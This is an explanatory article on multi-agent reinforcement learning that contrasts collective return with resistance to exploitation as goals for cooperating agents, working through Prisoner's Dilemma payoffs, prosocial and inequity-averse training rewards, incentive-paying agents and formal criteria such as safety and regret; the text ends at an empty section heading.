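# Maximizing collective return or resisting exploitation: two objectives for research on cooperating AI agents

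## Two goals for research on cooperating agents

Multi-agent reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which several programs, called agents, learn by trial and error in a shared environment. At every step each agent takes an action and receives a numerical reward, and over many repetitions it adjusts its behaviour to collect more. Some of this research deals with teams, such as a fleet of warehouse robots, whose members all receive the same reward. Much of the rest deals with agents that have separate rewards and can gain by working together but also at one another's expense. Researchers who want such agents to cooperate must decide what counts as success. Most have used the group's total reward. A rival goal is for an individual agent to cooperate with those who cooperate, resist exploitation by those who do not, and avoid ruinous conflicts.

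### Markov games

The usual mathematical model is the Markov game, also known as a stochastic game. It has N agents and a set of states, each a full description of the environment at one moment. In state s, each agent i chooses an action aᵢ, and these choices together form the joint action a. A transition function p(s′ | s, a) gives the probability that the next state is s′. Each agent has its own reward function rᵢ(s, a), so its reward can depend on what all the others do. In most experiments, an agent sees only part of the state, such as the grid squares near it.

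Agent i's policy, πᵢ, gives the probability of each possible action for each observation. An episode is one run of the game from start to reset, and the agent's return, Gᵢ, is the sum of its rewards over the episode. Learning algorithms commonly maximize a discounted return, in which a reward t steps away is multiplied by γᵗ, where γ is between 0 and 1.

An agent's score means little without knowing its co-players, because Gᵢ depends on every policy in the game. In self-play, the co-players come from the same training run and are often copies of the agent. Most published results come from self-play.

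Du, Leibo and colleagues (2023), in *A Review of Cooperation in Multi-agent Learning*, sort games by how the agents' rewards relate. In a team game, all agents share one reward function. In a competitive game, the rewards sum to zero, so one agent's gain is another's loss. Mixed-motive games fall between these two, with interests that partly agree and partly conflict. The two goals diverge in mixed-motive games, most sharply in social dilemmas, where each agent gains by acting selfishly but all do worse if everyone does so.

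### The Prisoner's Dilemma

The best-known social dilemma has two players and a single state. Each player either cooperates or defects, without knowing the other's choice. The first number in each cell is the payoff of the player who chooses the row.

| | Co-player cooperates | Co-player defects |
|---|---|---|
| **Cooperate** | 3, 3 | 0, 5 |
| **Defect** | 5, 0 | 1, 1 |

The four payoffs are T = 5, the temptation payoff for defecting against a cooperator; R = 3, the reward for mutual cooperation; P = 1, the punishment for mutual defection; and S = 0, the sucker's payoff for cooperating with a defector. The game's name comes from a story, told in DeepMind's *Understanding Agent Cooperation*, in which a suspect who testifies against a silent partner goes free while the partner serves three years in prison. If both testify, each serves two years, and if both stay silent, each serves one.

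A player does better by defecting whatever the co-player does, getting 5 (T) instead of 3 (R) against a cooperator and 1 (P) instead of 0 (S) against a defector. But if both defect, each gets 1 when they could have had 3. *Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning in Sequential Social Dilemmas* (Leibo, Zambaldi and colleagues, 2017) gives the general conditions for a social dilemma. R must exceed both P and S. Twice R must exceed T + S (here 6 against 5), so that steady cooperation yields more than taking turns exploiting each other. Players must also have a motive to defect, either greed (T > R) or fear (P > S). The Prisoner's Dilemma has both motives, Chicken has only greed, and the Stag Hunt has only fear.

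In the repeated game, the same two players meet round after round, and a strategy may depend on everything that has happened so far. Three strategies recur in this literature: always-cooperate, always-defect and tit-for-tat. Tit-for-tat, the simplest form of reciprocity, cooperates in the first round and then copies the co-player's previous move. The payoffs over ten rounds are as follows:

| Pairing | First player | Second player | Sum |
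|---|---|---|---|
| Always-cooperate with always-cooperate | 30 | 30 | 60 |
| Tit-for-tat with tit-for-tat | 30 | 30 | 60 |
| Always-cooperate with tit-for-tat | 30 | 30 | 60 |
| Always-cooperate with always-defect | 0 | 50 | 50 |
| Tit-for-tat with always-defect | 9 | 14 | 23 |
| Always-defect with always-defect | 10 | 10 | 20 |

### The two objectives

The first objective is to choose policies π₁, …, π_N, for all the agents that train together, that maximize the expected value of the collective return, G₁ + … + G_N. An experimenter can use the collective return as the reward that agents train on, as a score to report afterwards, or both.

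The second objective concerns how one agent's policy performs across a range of co-players, which its designer may not have chosen. The agent should earn high joint returns with willing partners, lose little to unwilling ones, and avoid the most destructive outcomes the game allows. No single formula covers all of this, so a designer has to decide which co-players to consider, how much loss is acceptable, and how much weight to give an unlikely disaster relative to everyday gains.

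Du and colleagues describe much of this goal when they write that an agent meeting strangers needs to reciprocate with like-minded partners and resist exploitation. The Cooperative AI Foundation's *The Sweeping Powers of Model-Free Opponent Shaping* likewise credits a family of training methods with producing agents that are hard to exploit and prefer mutually beneficial outcomes, though only in toy settings. Neither description includes avoiding the worst conflicts, which mainly concerns people who worry about powerful systems from rival developers.

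In the ten-round table, the two objectives favor different strategies. Against a fixed defector, always-cooperate produces a sum of 50 and tit-for-tat a sum of 23, so a designer who cared only about the sum would pick always-cooperate, which earns its owner nothing. A defector that can learn, however, may discover that it gets 14 by defecting against tit-for-tat and would get 30 by cooperating, which gives it a reason to cooperate. If it does, collective return rises to about 60. Whether reciprocity raises or lowers the total therefore depends on how the co-player responds to it.

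The three parts of the second objective can also conflict with one another. Always-defect is safe from exploitation in every pairing, but it earns only 10 against its own copy, while tit-for-tat earns 30 against its own. Tit-for-tat limits its losses by withdrawing cooperation, which reduces the pair's combined return. This reduction is small in the Prisoner's Dilemma because the worst joint outcome still gives each player 1. In a game where retaliation can destroy what both sides value, an agent that is hard to exploit could also help bring about the worst outcome.

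### The dispute before deep learning

Researchers were already arguing about the goals of multi-agent learning before the field adopted deep neural networks. In *If multi-agent learning is the answer, what is the question?*, Shoham, Powers and Grenager (2006) complained that the literature pursued several goals at once and often left them unstated, which made results hard to compare. They identified five agendas. The computational agenda is to use learning to calculate properties of a game, such as its equilibria (sets of strategies from which no player gains by departing alone). The descriptive agenda is to find out how people, animals or organizations actually learn. The agenda they called normative is to determine which learning rules are in equilibrium with each other. The last two agendas are prescriptive and concern how an agent ought to learn.

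Under the cooperative prescriptive agenda, a designer splits control of one system among several local controllers. The natural model is a game with a common payoff, and the obvious score is collective return, the value that the joint policy achieves. Equilibrium analysis rarely matters here because, as Shoham and colleagues put it, the agents have "no freedom to deviate from the prescribed algorithm". Later work on social dilemmas also used collective return as the score in games where each agent has its own reward, although the case for it is weaker there.

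The non-cooperative prescriptive agenda is the study of how a single agent can obtain high reward among a given class of opponents, some of which may also be learning. Shoham and Powers had proposed three requirements for such an agent's learning algorithm. The algorithm must come close to the best possible payoff against a chosen target class of opponents. Against any other opponent, its average reward must not fall more than a small margin below its security value, the highest average it can guarantee itself. It must also do well with copies of itself. In the Prisoner's Dilemma the security value is 1 a round. Against always-defect, tit-for-tat averages a tenth of a point less than that over ten rounds, and the gap shrinks in longer games. These requirements come near to the second objective on cooperation and exploitation, but they don't cover destructive outcomes.

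Shoham and colleagues also showed that "no regret", a popular and reasonable-looking standard, can rule out cooperation. An agent's regret is the extra payoff that some fixed action would have earned against the moves its opponents actually made, and the standard requires average regret to vanish over time. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, an agent that cooperates incurs 2 points of regret whenever its co-player cooperated and 1 point whenever its co-player defected. Only an agent that defects almost always can meet the standard, so two tit-for-tat players who earn 3 points a round forever fail it. The problem is that regret is calculated with the co-player's moves held fixed, although in a repeated game those moves respond to the agent's own. For this reason, they insisted that learning and teaching cannot be separated. In another of their examples, a player earns 2 points a round by sticking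 to its dominant action but 3 by steadily playing the other one, because the co-player learns to give a reply that is better for both.

Others contested the scheme itself. Stone (2007), in *Multiagent learning is not the answer. It is the question*, argued that multiagent learning is too broad for game theory to frame usefully. Fudenberg and Levine (2007), in *An economist's perspective on multi-agent learning*, argued that only some of the categories matter for economics.

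### How collective return became the standard score

Deep reinforcement learning let researchers move from payoff tables to games that resemble video games. Leibo and colleagues named the new setting the sequential social dilemma. It consists of a Markov game, a set of cooperative policies and a set of defecting policies. The long-run payoffs from matching these policies against each other must satisfy the conditions on T, R, P and S. Cooperation is then a way of behaving over many steps, which an agent has to learn.

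They built two such games. In Gathering, two agents collect apples worth 1 each, and either can fire a beam that removes the other from play for a while. In Wolfpack, two wolves hunt a prey and earn more when both are close at the capture. Agents in Gathering fired more when apples were scarce. Larger neural networks led to more defection in Gathering and less in Wolfpack, apparently because the harder skill is aiming the beam in Gathering and hunting together in Wolfpack. This was descriptive research in the sense of Shoham and colleagues. The researchers judged cooperation by how often agents fired and how many wolves were present at a capture, rather than by the sum of rewards.

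A few months later, Perolat, Beattie and colleagues (2017) introduced a utilitarian measure, based on the sum of returns, in *A multi-agent reinforcement learning model of common-pool resource appropriation*. They studied a larger group in an orchard where apples regrow only if some remain nearby. They wrote that no single number can adequately track such a system, so they also measured equality, sustainability (how late in the episode rewards arrive, on average) and peace (how much of the time agents are free of the beam's effect). As the agents became better harvesters, they stripped the orchard, until they collected less than half as many apples as when they had moved at random. Then they learned to use the beam to remove each other from the game. With fewer agents harvesting at any moment, the apples recovered. Total reward climbed slightly above its original level while peace steadily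 declined, so a reader who saw only the total would have concluded that the group had solved its problem.

Hughes, Leibo and colleagues (2018), in *Inequity aversion improves cooperation in intertemporal social dilemmas*, extended the definition to any number of players and called the utilitarian measure "collective return". They kept the orchard game under the name Harvest and added Cleanup, in which apples grow only if someone leaves the orchard to clear waste from the water supply. They reported collective return for both games, along with other measures, but argued against training on it, partly because agents that share a group reward overfit to the co-players they trained with. Their agents, which were penalized for earning more or less than others, raised the collective return, but Hughes and colleagues conceded that some were "quite exploitable".

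Du and colleagues found in 2023 that researchers treated collective return, or the equivalent average per agent, as important for all the methods the paper discussed for mixed-motive games. Most studies also measured cooperativeness, but there was little agreement on how to do so. Many of the measures, such as the amount of waste cleared or the share of coins an agent took in its own colour, made sense in only one game.

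That probably explains much of the sum's success. It is one number, it exists for any game with rewards, and it puts methods as different as binding contracts and altruistic rewards on the same scale. It also suits these experiments because the experimenter trains every agent in the orchard, so the total includes no unwelcome gains by outsiders. Under those conditions, a group of unconditional cooperators and a group of reciprocators can both score 60, as in the table above, and an experimenter who looks only at the score can't tell them apart.

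Some benchmarks do place trained agents among co-players they have never met. One is Melting Pot, a suite of more than 50 games and 250 test scenarios. Sequential social dilemmas are also still used as test problems, and Guo, Shi and colleagues (2025) rebuilt a set of them in *SocialJax* to run faster on modern hardware. But methods for dealing with unfamiliar co-players have lagged behind the tests, and Du and colleagues still counted relatively few reinforcement learning methods designed for this.

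## How training on group reward produces agents that others exploit

The bluntest way to train agents on collective return is to pay all of them the same team reward. A milder way is to mix each agent's own reward with its co-players' rewards. Peysakhovich and Lerer (2017), in *Prosocial learning agents solve generalized Stag Hunts better than selfish ones*, give the mixture for two players:

uᵢ = (1 − α) rᵢ + α rⱼ

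Here rⱼ is the co-player's reward, and uᵢ is the quantity agent i learns to increase. At α = 0 the agent is selfish. At α = 0.5 it counts both rewards equally, which leads to the same choices as maximizing their sum. At α = 1 it ignores its own reward. Researchers call agents with α above zero prosocial. In larger groups the designer must decide whether to mix in the average of everyone's reward or the total. Peysakhovich and Lerer used the average, because the total would outweigh the agent's own reward.

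### Why the agent never learns to withdraw cooperation

In a Prisoner's Dilemma with T = 5, R = 3, P = 1 and S = 0, consider an agent trained on the sum of both players' payoffs. Against a cooperator, it receives 6 for cooperating (2R) and 5 for defecting (T + S). Against a defector, it receives 5 for cooperating (T + S) and 2 for defecting (2P). Cooperation earns more in both cases, so training pushes the agent to cooperate in every situation and gives it no incentive to track whether its co-player has defected.

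The defector then collects 5 a round while the agent's owner gets 0, one point below the security value. Judged by collective return, this is better than the alternative, mutual defection, because the payoffs sum to 5 instead of 2. The same holds in any Prisoner's Dilemma where T + S exceeds 2P. This is equivalent to T − P exceeding P − S, which means that the exploiter gains more than the victim loses compared with mutual defection. Here the exploiter gains 4 and the victim loses 1.

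Not every social dilemma meets this condition. If T = 5, R = 4, P = 3 and S = 0, then T + S is 5 and 2P is 6, so an agent trained on the sum does better by defecting against a defector, as a reciprocating agent would. The problem arises in games where the exploiter gains more than the victim loses.

Lowering α doesn't help in the original game. Cooperating with a defector becomes the better choice once α reaches (P − S)/(T − S), which is 0.2, but cooperating with a cooperator becomes better only at (T − R)/(T − S), which is 0.4. Between those values the agent cooperates with defectors and defects against cooperators, the reverse of reciprocity. Peysakhovich and Lerer recommend keeping α at or below 0.5, so that the agent lowers its own payoff only when doing so raises the sum of both players' payoffs. In the Prisoner's Dilemma that limit doesn't prevent exploitation, because cooperating with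 a defector raises the sum.

### Social value orientation

Psychologists use the term social value orientation for a person's preferred division of resources between self and others. McKee, Gemp and colleagues (2020), in *Social Diversity and Social Preferences in Mixed-Motive Reinforcement Learning*, turned it into a training reward. They divided the average reward of the other agents by the agent's own reward and took the arctangent, which gives an angle. The angle is 0° if the agent earns everything, 45° if it earns as much as the others do on average, and 90° if it earns nothing. Each agent has a target angle and pays a penalty for missing it:

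uᵢ = rᵢ − w · |target angle − actual angle|

The weight w sets the size of the penalty. McKee and colleagues call agents with a target of 0° individualistic, those with 45° prosocial and those with 90° altruistic.

McKee and colleagues trained populations of 30 agents on Cleanup and on HarvestPatch, a variant of Harvest in which apples grow in separate patches and a patch dies permanently when an agent takes its last apple. In each episode, five agents from the population played together for 1,000 steps. For each game, they trained 12 populations in which all agents had the same target and 80 in which the targets varied around a mean. They measured equality on a scale from 0, where one agent receives everything, to 1, where all receive the same.

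| Population | HarvestPatch: collective return | HarvestPatch: equality | Cleanup: collective return | Cleanup: equality |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All at 0° | 588 | 0.90 | −10 | 0.16 |
| All at 45° | 666 | 0.97 | 1 | 0.54 |
| All at 90° | 1,553 | 0.29 | 564 | 0.41 |
| Varied, mean 75° | 1,168 | 0.76 | 1,939 | 0.87 |

Among the uniform populations, the altruists had by far the highest collective return in both games, but a small number of agents received most of that reward while the rest worked for them. Every agent had learned from a penalty that shrank as the others earned more. Some agents still had to collect the reward, so a few specialized in collecting it. McKee and colleagues concluded that collective return, which they call the traditional measure in the field, "can mask high levels of inequality".

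They also observe that agents with a shared reward keep doing the prosocial work however much the make-up of their group changes. Such an agent will keep cleaning the river for whoever is in the orchard. The experiment didn't add a selfish outsider to exploit it, but a closer look at one mixed population in each game gives some idea of who would benefit. Although the agents in each population had trained together, the more altruistic ones, those with higher targets, cleaned more of the river in Cleanup, and in both games the players around them earned more relative to them.

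### Inequity aversion

The inequity-averse agents of Hughes and colleagues trained on this reward:

uᵢ = rᵢ − a/(N − 1) · Σ max(rⱼ − rᵢ, 0) − b/(N − 1) · Σ max(rᵢ − rⱼ, 0)

Both sums run over all the other agents. The first penalizes an agent for having less reward than others, which Hughes and colleagues compare to envy, and the second for having more, which they compare to guilt. In a grid game, agents collect rewards at different moments, so the comparison uses running totals in which older rewards count for progressively less. Every agent can see everyone's total.

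The two penalties worked in different games. Guilt raised collective return in Cleanup when enough agents had it, but raised it only slightly in Harvest when all five had it. Envy did not help in Cleanup, but it raised collective return much more than guilt did in Harvest, even when only one agent in five had it, because the envious agent used a beam to fine those who harvested too much.

Whether others can exploit such agents depends on how the penalties change the payoffs the agents learn from. The table below applies each reward to one round of the Prisoner's Dilemma with the original payoffs. Its figures for social value orientation use an assumed penalty of 3 points for missing the target by 45°.

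| Training reward | Cooperate with a cooperator | Defect against a cooperator | Cooperate with a defector | Defect against a defector |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Own reward only | 3 | 5 | 0 | 1 |
| Sum of both rewards | 6 | 5 | 5 | 2 |
| Target angle of 90° | 0 | −1 | 0 | −2 |
| Target angle of 45° | 3 | 2 | −3 | 1 |
| Guilt only (b = 0.5) | 3 | 2.5 | 0 | 1 |
| Envy only (a = 5) | 3 | 5 | −25 | 1 |

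Agents that train on the sum of everyone's rewards, or with a target of 90°, do best by cooperating with everyone, so any defector can exploit them. Agents with a target of 45° or with guilt do best by reciprocating: they cooperate with cooperators and defect against defectors. But two such agents have no reason to leave mutual defection, because neither is ahead, and this may be why the 45° populations earned almost nothing in Cleanup. Envious agents defect against everyone, so they are safe from exploitation, but they help a group only by punishing others.

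The table seems to contradict Hughes and colleagues, who admitted that some of their agents were quite exploitable. The number of players probably explains the difference. In a two-player game, an agent that stops cooperating affects only the defector. In Cleanup, an agent can't withdraw cooperation from a free-rider alone. If a guilty agent stops cleaning because one player is free-riding, it soon earns more than the players still cleaning and is penalized for it, so it has a reason to keep working.

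An envious agent can also mistake a high earner for a cheat. In *Fairness over Equality*, Demir, Aydın and colleagues (2026) gave half of the ten agents in a Harvest game 1.5 points per apple and the other half 0.5. With inequity aversion, the low earners stopped moving. With social value orientation, they aimed their beam specifically at the high earners, since knocking a richer agent out of the game narrows the gap in earnings. Demir and colleagues fixed this by comparing each agent's earnings with that agent's own range of earnings so far. In their version of Harvest, both kinds of agents then cooperated more.

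### Paying others to cooperate

Yang, Li and colleagues (2020), in *Learning to Incentivize Other Learning Agents*, wanted cooperation without a common reward, partly because self-interested parties may refuse to adopt one. In their method, LIO, each agent learns a function that sets how much reward it gives the others for their actions. After an episode, the agents update their policies, counting what they received from others as reward. After a second episode, each agent adjusts its function to increase its own reward from the game, minus a penalty for the reward it gave out. They proved that two LIO agents with exact knowledge of each other's learning converge to mutual cooperation in the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma.

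Another test of LIO used a game called Escape Room. In the two-player version, one agent must pull a lever, losing 1 point, so that the other can leave through a door and gain 10. An agent that wants to leave therefore has good reason to reward the other for pulling the lever.

The payer also has good reason to stop paying once the other agent has acquired the habit. Chelărescu (2021), in *Mitigating Exploitation caused by Incentivization in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, a master's thesis, studied this possibility. Chelărescu measured exploitation as the amount an agent would have gained by learning independently:

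exploitation = max(0, return as an independent learner − return with LIO)

He reduced the reward for leaving from 10 to 1.1. Independent learners then stayed where they were and earned 0 each. Under LIO, one agent learned to pull the lever and kept pulling it after the payments had stopped, while the other collected the reward at the door. By the game's payoffs, the pair's return is then 1.1 − 1 = 0.1, which an experimenter who looked only at the sum would count as an improvement over independent learners.

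In Cleanup, one LIO agent harvested apples and transferred reward to the other for cleaning. The harvester finished with about −60 and the cleaner with about +100, while independent learners earned about 5 each. LIO therefore raised collective return from about 10 to about 40 but left the harvester about 65 points worse off. Chelărescu also let agents in Escape Room refuse these transfers. This ended the exploitation but also the cooperation, and both agents went back to earning 0.

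These results come from two small two-agent games, and the result from the first depends on the altered reward. With the original reward of 10, independent learners rush to the closed door and lose a point each, so by Chelărescu's measure an agent that pulls the lever and gets no reward is no worse off than they are. Still, the Cleanup results show that collective return can badly misrepresent how a single agent fares.

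In larger groups, agents that pay to encourage cooperation can also lose out to agents that leave this to others. *Birds of a Feather Flock Together* (Dong, Wang et al., 2021) analyzes a ten-player game in which contributing to a common pool costs 1 and adds 3 to the pool. A player can also pay 0.35 to fine a defector 2 points. Contributors who leave the fining to others get the same benefits without paying for it, so fining dies out and contributions then collapse. The paper reports a similar pattern in Cleanup, where some agents rewarded the cleaners, others relied on them to do so, and the team's return rose and fell. LIO learned to cooperate in Cleanup with three agents but did less well with more.

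The remedy was an extra training term that pushes agents that behave alike in the game to reward and punish alike too. Cooperation became stable, but again among agents that had learned together. An outsider trained without the extra term could still leave the rewarding and punishing to the others.

### Randomized preferences and the limits of the benchmarks

Reward sharing can also produce reciprocity. *Emergent Reciprocity and Team Formation from Randomized Uncertain Social Preferences* (2020) describes a method, RUSP, that draws a new mixture of rewards for each episode, so an agent may share its co-player's rewards in one episode and not in the next. Each agent sees only a noisy version of the mixture and a measure of how noisy it is, and the noise differs between agents. An agent therefore can't be sure whether its co-player shares its rewards, and the co-player's actions become useful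 evidence of whether it does.

In a Prisoner's Dilemma of about ten rounds, RUSP agents learned to cooperate with each other and to defect more often against a player that always defected than against one that always cooperated. They did so even in tests without reward sharing. This behavior depended on the noise differing between agents. When both agents saw the same noisy information, they ended up defecting. When they saw different noisy samples but had the same level of uncertainty, they cooperated, but often kept cooperating with a player that always defected. Replacing a tenth of the agents in training with earlier versions of themselves also helped.

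The paper acknowledges that RUSP does not solve every problem. It worked less well for reputation, where an agent has to judge a player by how it treated a third player, and in a survival game where agents fight over food.

In Harvest and Cleanup, by contrast, uncertainty made no important difference. Agents that knew their randomized prosocial preferences for certain reached collective returns comparable to those of earlier methods. So the uncertainty that made agents reciprocal in the Prisoner's Dilemma was unnecessary for a high score in two of the field's standard games. A high collective return in these games therefore can't be taken as a sign of reciprocity, though this doesn't prove that the agents without uncertainty were exploitable there.

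Even when group return is the goal, the score may not separate methods well. *D3C* (2020), which presents a rival way of getting agents to share rewards, notes that the LIO experiments used an easier version of Cleanup in which apples grew quickly and agents always faced the same way. Yang and colleagues had reported that ordinary actor-critic reinforcement learning agents fell short of the best group return there. In the D3C experiments, however, a similar algorithm came close to the maximum, as did D3C and LIO.

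Recent work still relies on group return, though seldom on its own. Demir and colleagues reported average return per agent, broken down by type of agent, along with measures such as sustainability, peace and how often agents fired at each other. All their agents had trained together. In *The challenge of hidden gifts in multi-agent reinforcement learning*, Malenfant and Richards scored agents by cumulative reward and by how often a group earned a collective bonus. Their agents had to share a single key, and an agent lost nothing by leaving it for another. That task is fully cooperative, so a group score suits it, and the paper is weak evidence about how researchers score agents in social dilemmas. Both papers fit what Du and colleagues found in 2023, but they are a small sample.

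### The defence of collective return

Training on others' rewards can benefit an agent even if its designer cares only about that agent. Peysakhovich and Lerer showed this for the Stag Hunt, where two players choose between hunting a stag and foraging. Suppose each gets 2 if both hunt, a forager always gets 1, and a lone hunter loses 1. A selfish player should hunt only if it thinks its partner is at least two-thirds likely to hunt. For a player that weights both players' rewards equally (α = 0.5), the threshold is one third, so learners who initially doubt that their partner will hunt are more likely to end up hunting together. Peysakhovich and Lerer proved that raising either player's α enlarges the set of starting beliefs from which both end up hunting.

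In experiments with two players, one prosocial agent helped almost as much as two. In groups of five, making the central player in a star-shaped network prosocial often led the others to cooperate, but a single prosocial agent had little influence when every player played with every other. In a game where everyone's payoff depended on the lowest effort any player made, the group coordinated poorly even when all five were prosocial. A lone prosocial agent raised its own payoff in a two-player harvesting game, but gained little in a grid game where the stag chased the nearest player.

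In the Stag Hunt, a player whose partner hunts stag earns more by hunting stag too, so exploitation isn't a problem. But a player in the Prisoner's Dilemma earns more by defecting on a partner who cooperates. Peysakhovich and Lerer warn that a prosocial agent may be exploited in a social dilemma, and they suggest conditional cooperation for such games. They add that an agent does better playing selfishly when its partner can't adapt.

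A second defence is that all the agents may have the same owner. If one company runs every robot in a warehouse, it loses nothing when one robot does all the work and another gets the credit. In Chelărescu's Cleanup game, a single owner would receive both the −60 and the +100. Collective return is then what the owner wants to maximize, as in the cooperative agenda of Shoham and colleagues. The argument fails once the agents act for different people, and even a single operator has to be sure that no outsider can enter the system.

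The most interesting defence is that a farsighted agent would punish defectors to increase the sum. The earlier calculation assumed a defector that never changes. Suppose instead that, in a game of 100 rounds, the co-player will switch to cooperation after the agent has defected for n rounds. If the agent always cooperates, the co-player keeps defecting and the sum is 500. If the agent defects for n rounds and then cooperates, the sum is 2n + 6(100 − n), which is larger as long as n is below 25. An agent that maximized the sum and could foresee this would punish for up to 24 rounds, because mutual cooperation is worth more to the group than exploitation (2R > T + S).

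Ordinary reinforcement learning agents don't foresee such changes. They treat their co-players as part of the environment and learn from what happens within an episode, but a co-player may need many episodes to change its policy. Yang and colleagues made the same point about payments. But even a very farsighted agent that cares only about the sum will punish only if it expects the co-player to give in, because punishment lowers the sum from 5 to 2 in every round it lasts. Against a co-player that never gives in, it goes back to cooperating and gets 0. A selfish agent, or one with a duty to its owner, gains a point a round by withdrawing. A rival that can make itself stubborn, or convincingly appear so, can therefore still exploit the sum-maximizer.

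### The welfare criterion or the training population

Agents trained on group reward may be exploitable partly because of their training partners. If they train only with each other, they soon meet only cooperators and have little chance to learn about defectors. *Heterogeneous Social Value Orientation Leads to Meaningful Diversity in Sequential Social Dilemmas* (2023) also points to the opposite problem, that agents unable to adapt to newcomers miss chances to cooperate. It describes learning a best response to a varied set of co-players as a promising approach.

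The results of McKee and colleagues offer some support for varied populations. In HarvestPatch, the median agent earned 27.8 in mixed populations and 15.8 in uniform ones. In Cleanup, the figures were 14.4 and 4.2. But the agents earned these returns with others from the same population, so the figures do not directly measure how they would fare against a determined defector.

The payoffs of the Prisoner's Dilemma suggest that changing the training population would only partly protect an agent from exploitation. If a designer adds players that always defect but keeps the sum of both players' payoffs as the reward, the agent will still learn to cooperate with them, because the sum is 5 when it cooperates and 2 when it defects. If the added players start cooperating when punished during an episode, the agent can learn to punish them. Teaching it to protect itself from defectors who don't respond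 to punishment would require changing the reward as well as the population. An agent trained on its own reward with a mixture of always-defect and tit-for-tat players has reason to defect against the former and to cooperate with the latter until near the end of the game.

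## What resisting exploitation means and how it is measured

Researchers test whether an agent resists exploitation in at least four ways. They check whether the agent earned as much as it could have guaranteed itself, whether it earned as much as its co-player, whether the co-player could gain by defecting, and whether the agent would have done better by playing differently. An agent can pass one of these tests and fail another, and an agent that never cooperates passes several.

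### Four definitions

In a long repeated game where agent i plays strategy π and its co-player j plays σ, let vᵢ(π, σ) and vⱼ(π, σ) be their respective average rewards per round. A loss in a few early rounds does not affect these long-run averages. The examples use the Prisoner's Dilemma with T = 5, R = 3, P = 1 and S = 0.

An agent is safe if no co-player can hold its average below its security value, SVᵢ:

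vᵢ(π, σ) ≥ SVᵢ for every σ, where SVᵢ = max over π′ of min over σ′ of vᵢ(π′, σ′)

In the Prisoner's Dilemma, where SVᵢ is 1, always-defect and tit-for-tat are both safe. But a safe agent may still let the co-player take most of the gains. Suppose an agent tolerates a defection every third round and defects forever if the co-player defects more often. If the co-player defects every third round, the agent averages 2 a round and the co-player averages 3.67, yet the agent is still safe.

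An agent is unbeatable if no co-player ever earns more than it does:

vᵢ(π, σ) ≥ vⱼ(π, σ) for every σ

Ueda (2023), in *Unexploitable games and unbeatable strategies*, gives this definition for any number of players and notes that other researchers call such strategies rivals. Tit-for-tat is one such strategy. After exploiting tit-for-tat once, a co-player must cooperate while tit-for-tat defects before it can exploit tit-for-tat again. The co-player therefore finishes at most 5 points ahead, however long the game lasts, and its average lead per round approaches zero.

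In the Prisoner's Dilemma, every unbeatable agent is also safe, because the two payoffs always add up to at least 2 and the agent gets at least half. In Chicken, an unbeatable agent can be unsafe. Each player dares or yields. Two darers get 0 each, two yielders get 2 each, and a darer who meets a yielder gets 4 and leaves the yielder 1. An agent that always dares is unbeatable, but it gets 0 against another darer, when it could have guaranteed itself 1 by yielding.

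The co-player has no gain from defecting if it can do no better than to cooperate throughout:

vⱼ(π, σ) ≤ vⱼ(π, always-cooperate) for every σ

Tit-for-tat meets this condition in a long game. A co-player that defects once gains 2 points (5 instead of 3) but loses 3 when it returns to cooperation (0 instead of 3). A more forgiving version, which overlooks each defection with probability q, also meets the condition if q is at most one third. At q = 0.3, the co-player gets 3 a round by cooperating, 2.95 by alternating between cooperation and defection, and 2.2 by always defecting. But the agent earns only 0.7 a round against a constant defector, so it is neither safe nor unbeatable.

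Another standard is low regret. The version that rules out cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma, called external regret, holds the co-player's moves fixed:

external regret = max over a of the average of [r(a, bₜ) − r(aₜ, bₜ)]

Here aₜ and bₜ are the moves that the agent and the co-player made in round t. Loftin and Oliehoek (2022), in *On the Impossibility of Learning to Cooperate with Adaptive Partner Strategies*, use a measure that lets the co-player respond to the alternative:

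adaptive regret = max over e in E of vᵢ(e, σ) − vᵢ(π, σ)

E is a set of alternative strategies, such as always-cooperate and always-defect. External regret and adaptive regret can rank agents in opposite orders. Against tit-for-tat, an agent that always defects has an external regret of 0 but an adaptive regret of 2, because it earns 1 per round when steady cooperation would have earned it 3. An agent that always cooperates has an external regret of 2 and an adaptive regret of 0.

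Always-defect is safe and unbeatable, and it has zero external regret against every co-player. Yet it never cooperates, even with a copy of itself. Measuring safety and unbeatability therefore can't replace testing whether an agent cooperates with willing partners.

### Three requirements for a learning algorithm

Safety is one of the three requirements for a learning algorithm outlined earlier, which Powers and Shoham state formally in *New Criteria and a New Algorithm for Learning in Multi-Agent Systems*. For any small ε and δ, the algorithm must meet all three with probability at least 1 − δ, after a number of rounds that grows only polynomially as ε and δ shrink.

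- Targeted optimality: against any co-player in a chosen target class, the agent's average reward is within ε of what a best response would earn.
- Compatibility: against its own copy, the average is within ε of what the agent would get in its least favourable Nash equilibrium, leaving out equilibria that are worse for some player and better for none than another equilibrium.
- Safety: against anyone else, the average is within ε of the security value.

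The algorithm starts with a bullying strategy, which is the one that would earn it the most if the co-player played a best response, and waits for the co-player to give in. If the co-player appears to choose its moves from the same probabilities in every round, the algorithm switches to a best response. Otherwise, it keeps bullying if that has produced high payoffs, and if not, it keeps adjusting to the co-player's recent moves. Whenever its average payoff drops too far below the security value, it plays its safest strategy for a while.

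How demanding these requirements are depends on the target class. Powers and Shoham proved their result for stationary co-players, which ignore the history of the game. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, defection is the best response to every such co-player. If the compatibility requirement refers to the equilibria of a single round, mutual defection is also the only equilibrium, so an agent that always defects meets all three requirements.

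Powers, Shoham and Vu (2006), in *A general criterion and an algorithmic framework for learning in multi-agent systems*, closed this gap by requiring self-play to be Pareto efficient, meaning that no other outcome would make one copy better off without making the other worse off. This requirement rules out mutual defection. They also gave algorithms for a target class of adaptive co-players with limited memory, such as tit-for-tat.

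Some co-players make it impossible to recover from an early mistake. Powers and colleagues describe one that cooperates until the agent first defects and another that cooperates until the agent first cooperates. Each then defects forever. No agent can do as well as possible against both, because its first move makes one of them defect permanently. Powers and colleagues therefore judge an algorithm only against what is still achievable after an initial period of exploration.

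Powers and colleagues also consider the objection that an outsider could study the algorithm and design a strategy to exploit it. They reply that in many games the outsider would do best by coordinating with the agent, and that in hostile games the agent still has its security value. This reply is weaker in Chicken, where a guarantee of safety can invite exploitation. As they acknowledge, a player who knows that its co-player insists on its security value should always dare. The safe agent then yields and gets 1, while the darer gets 4.

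### Extortioners, partners and rivals

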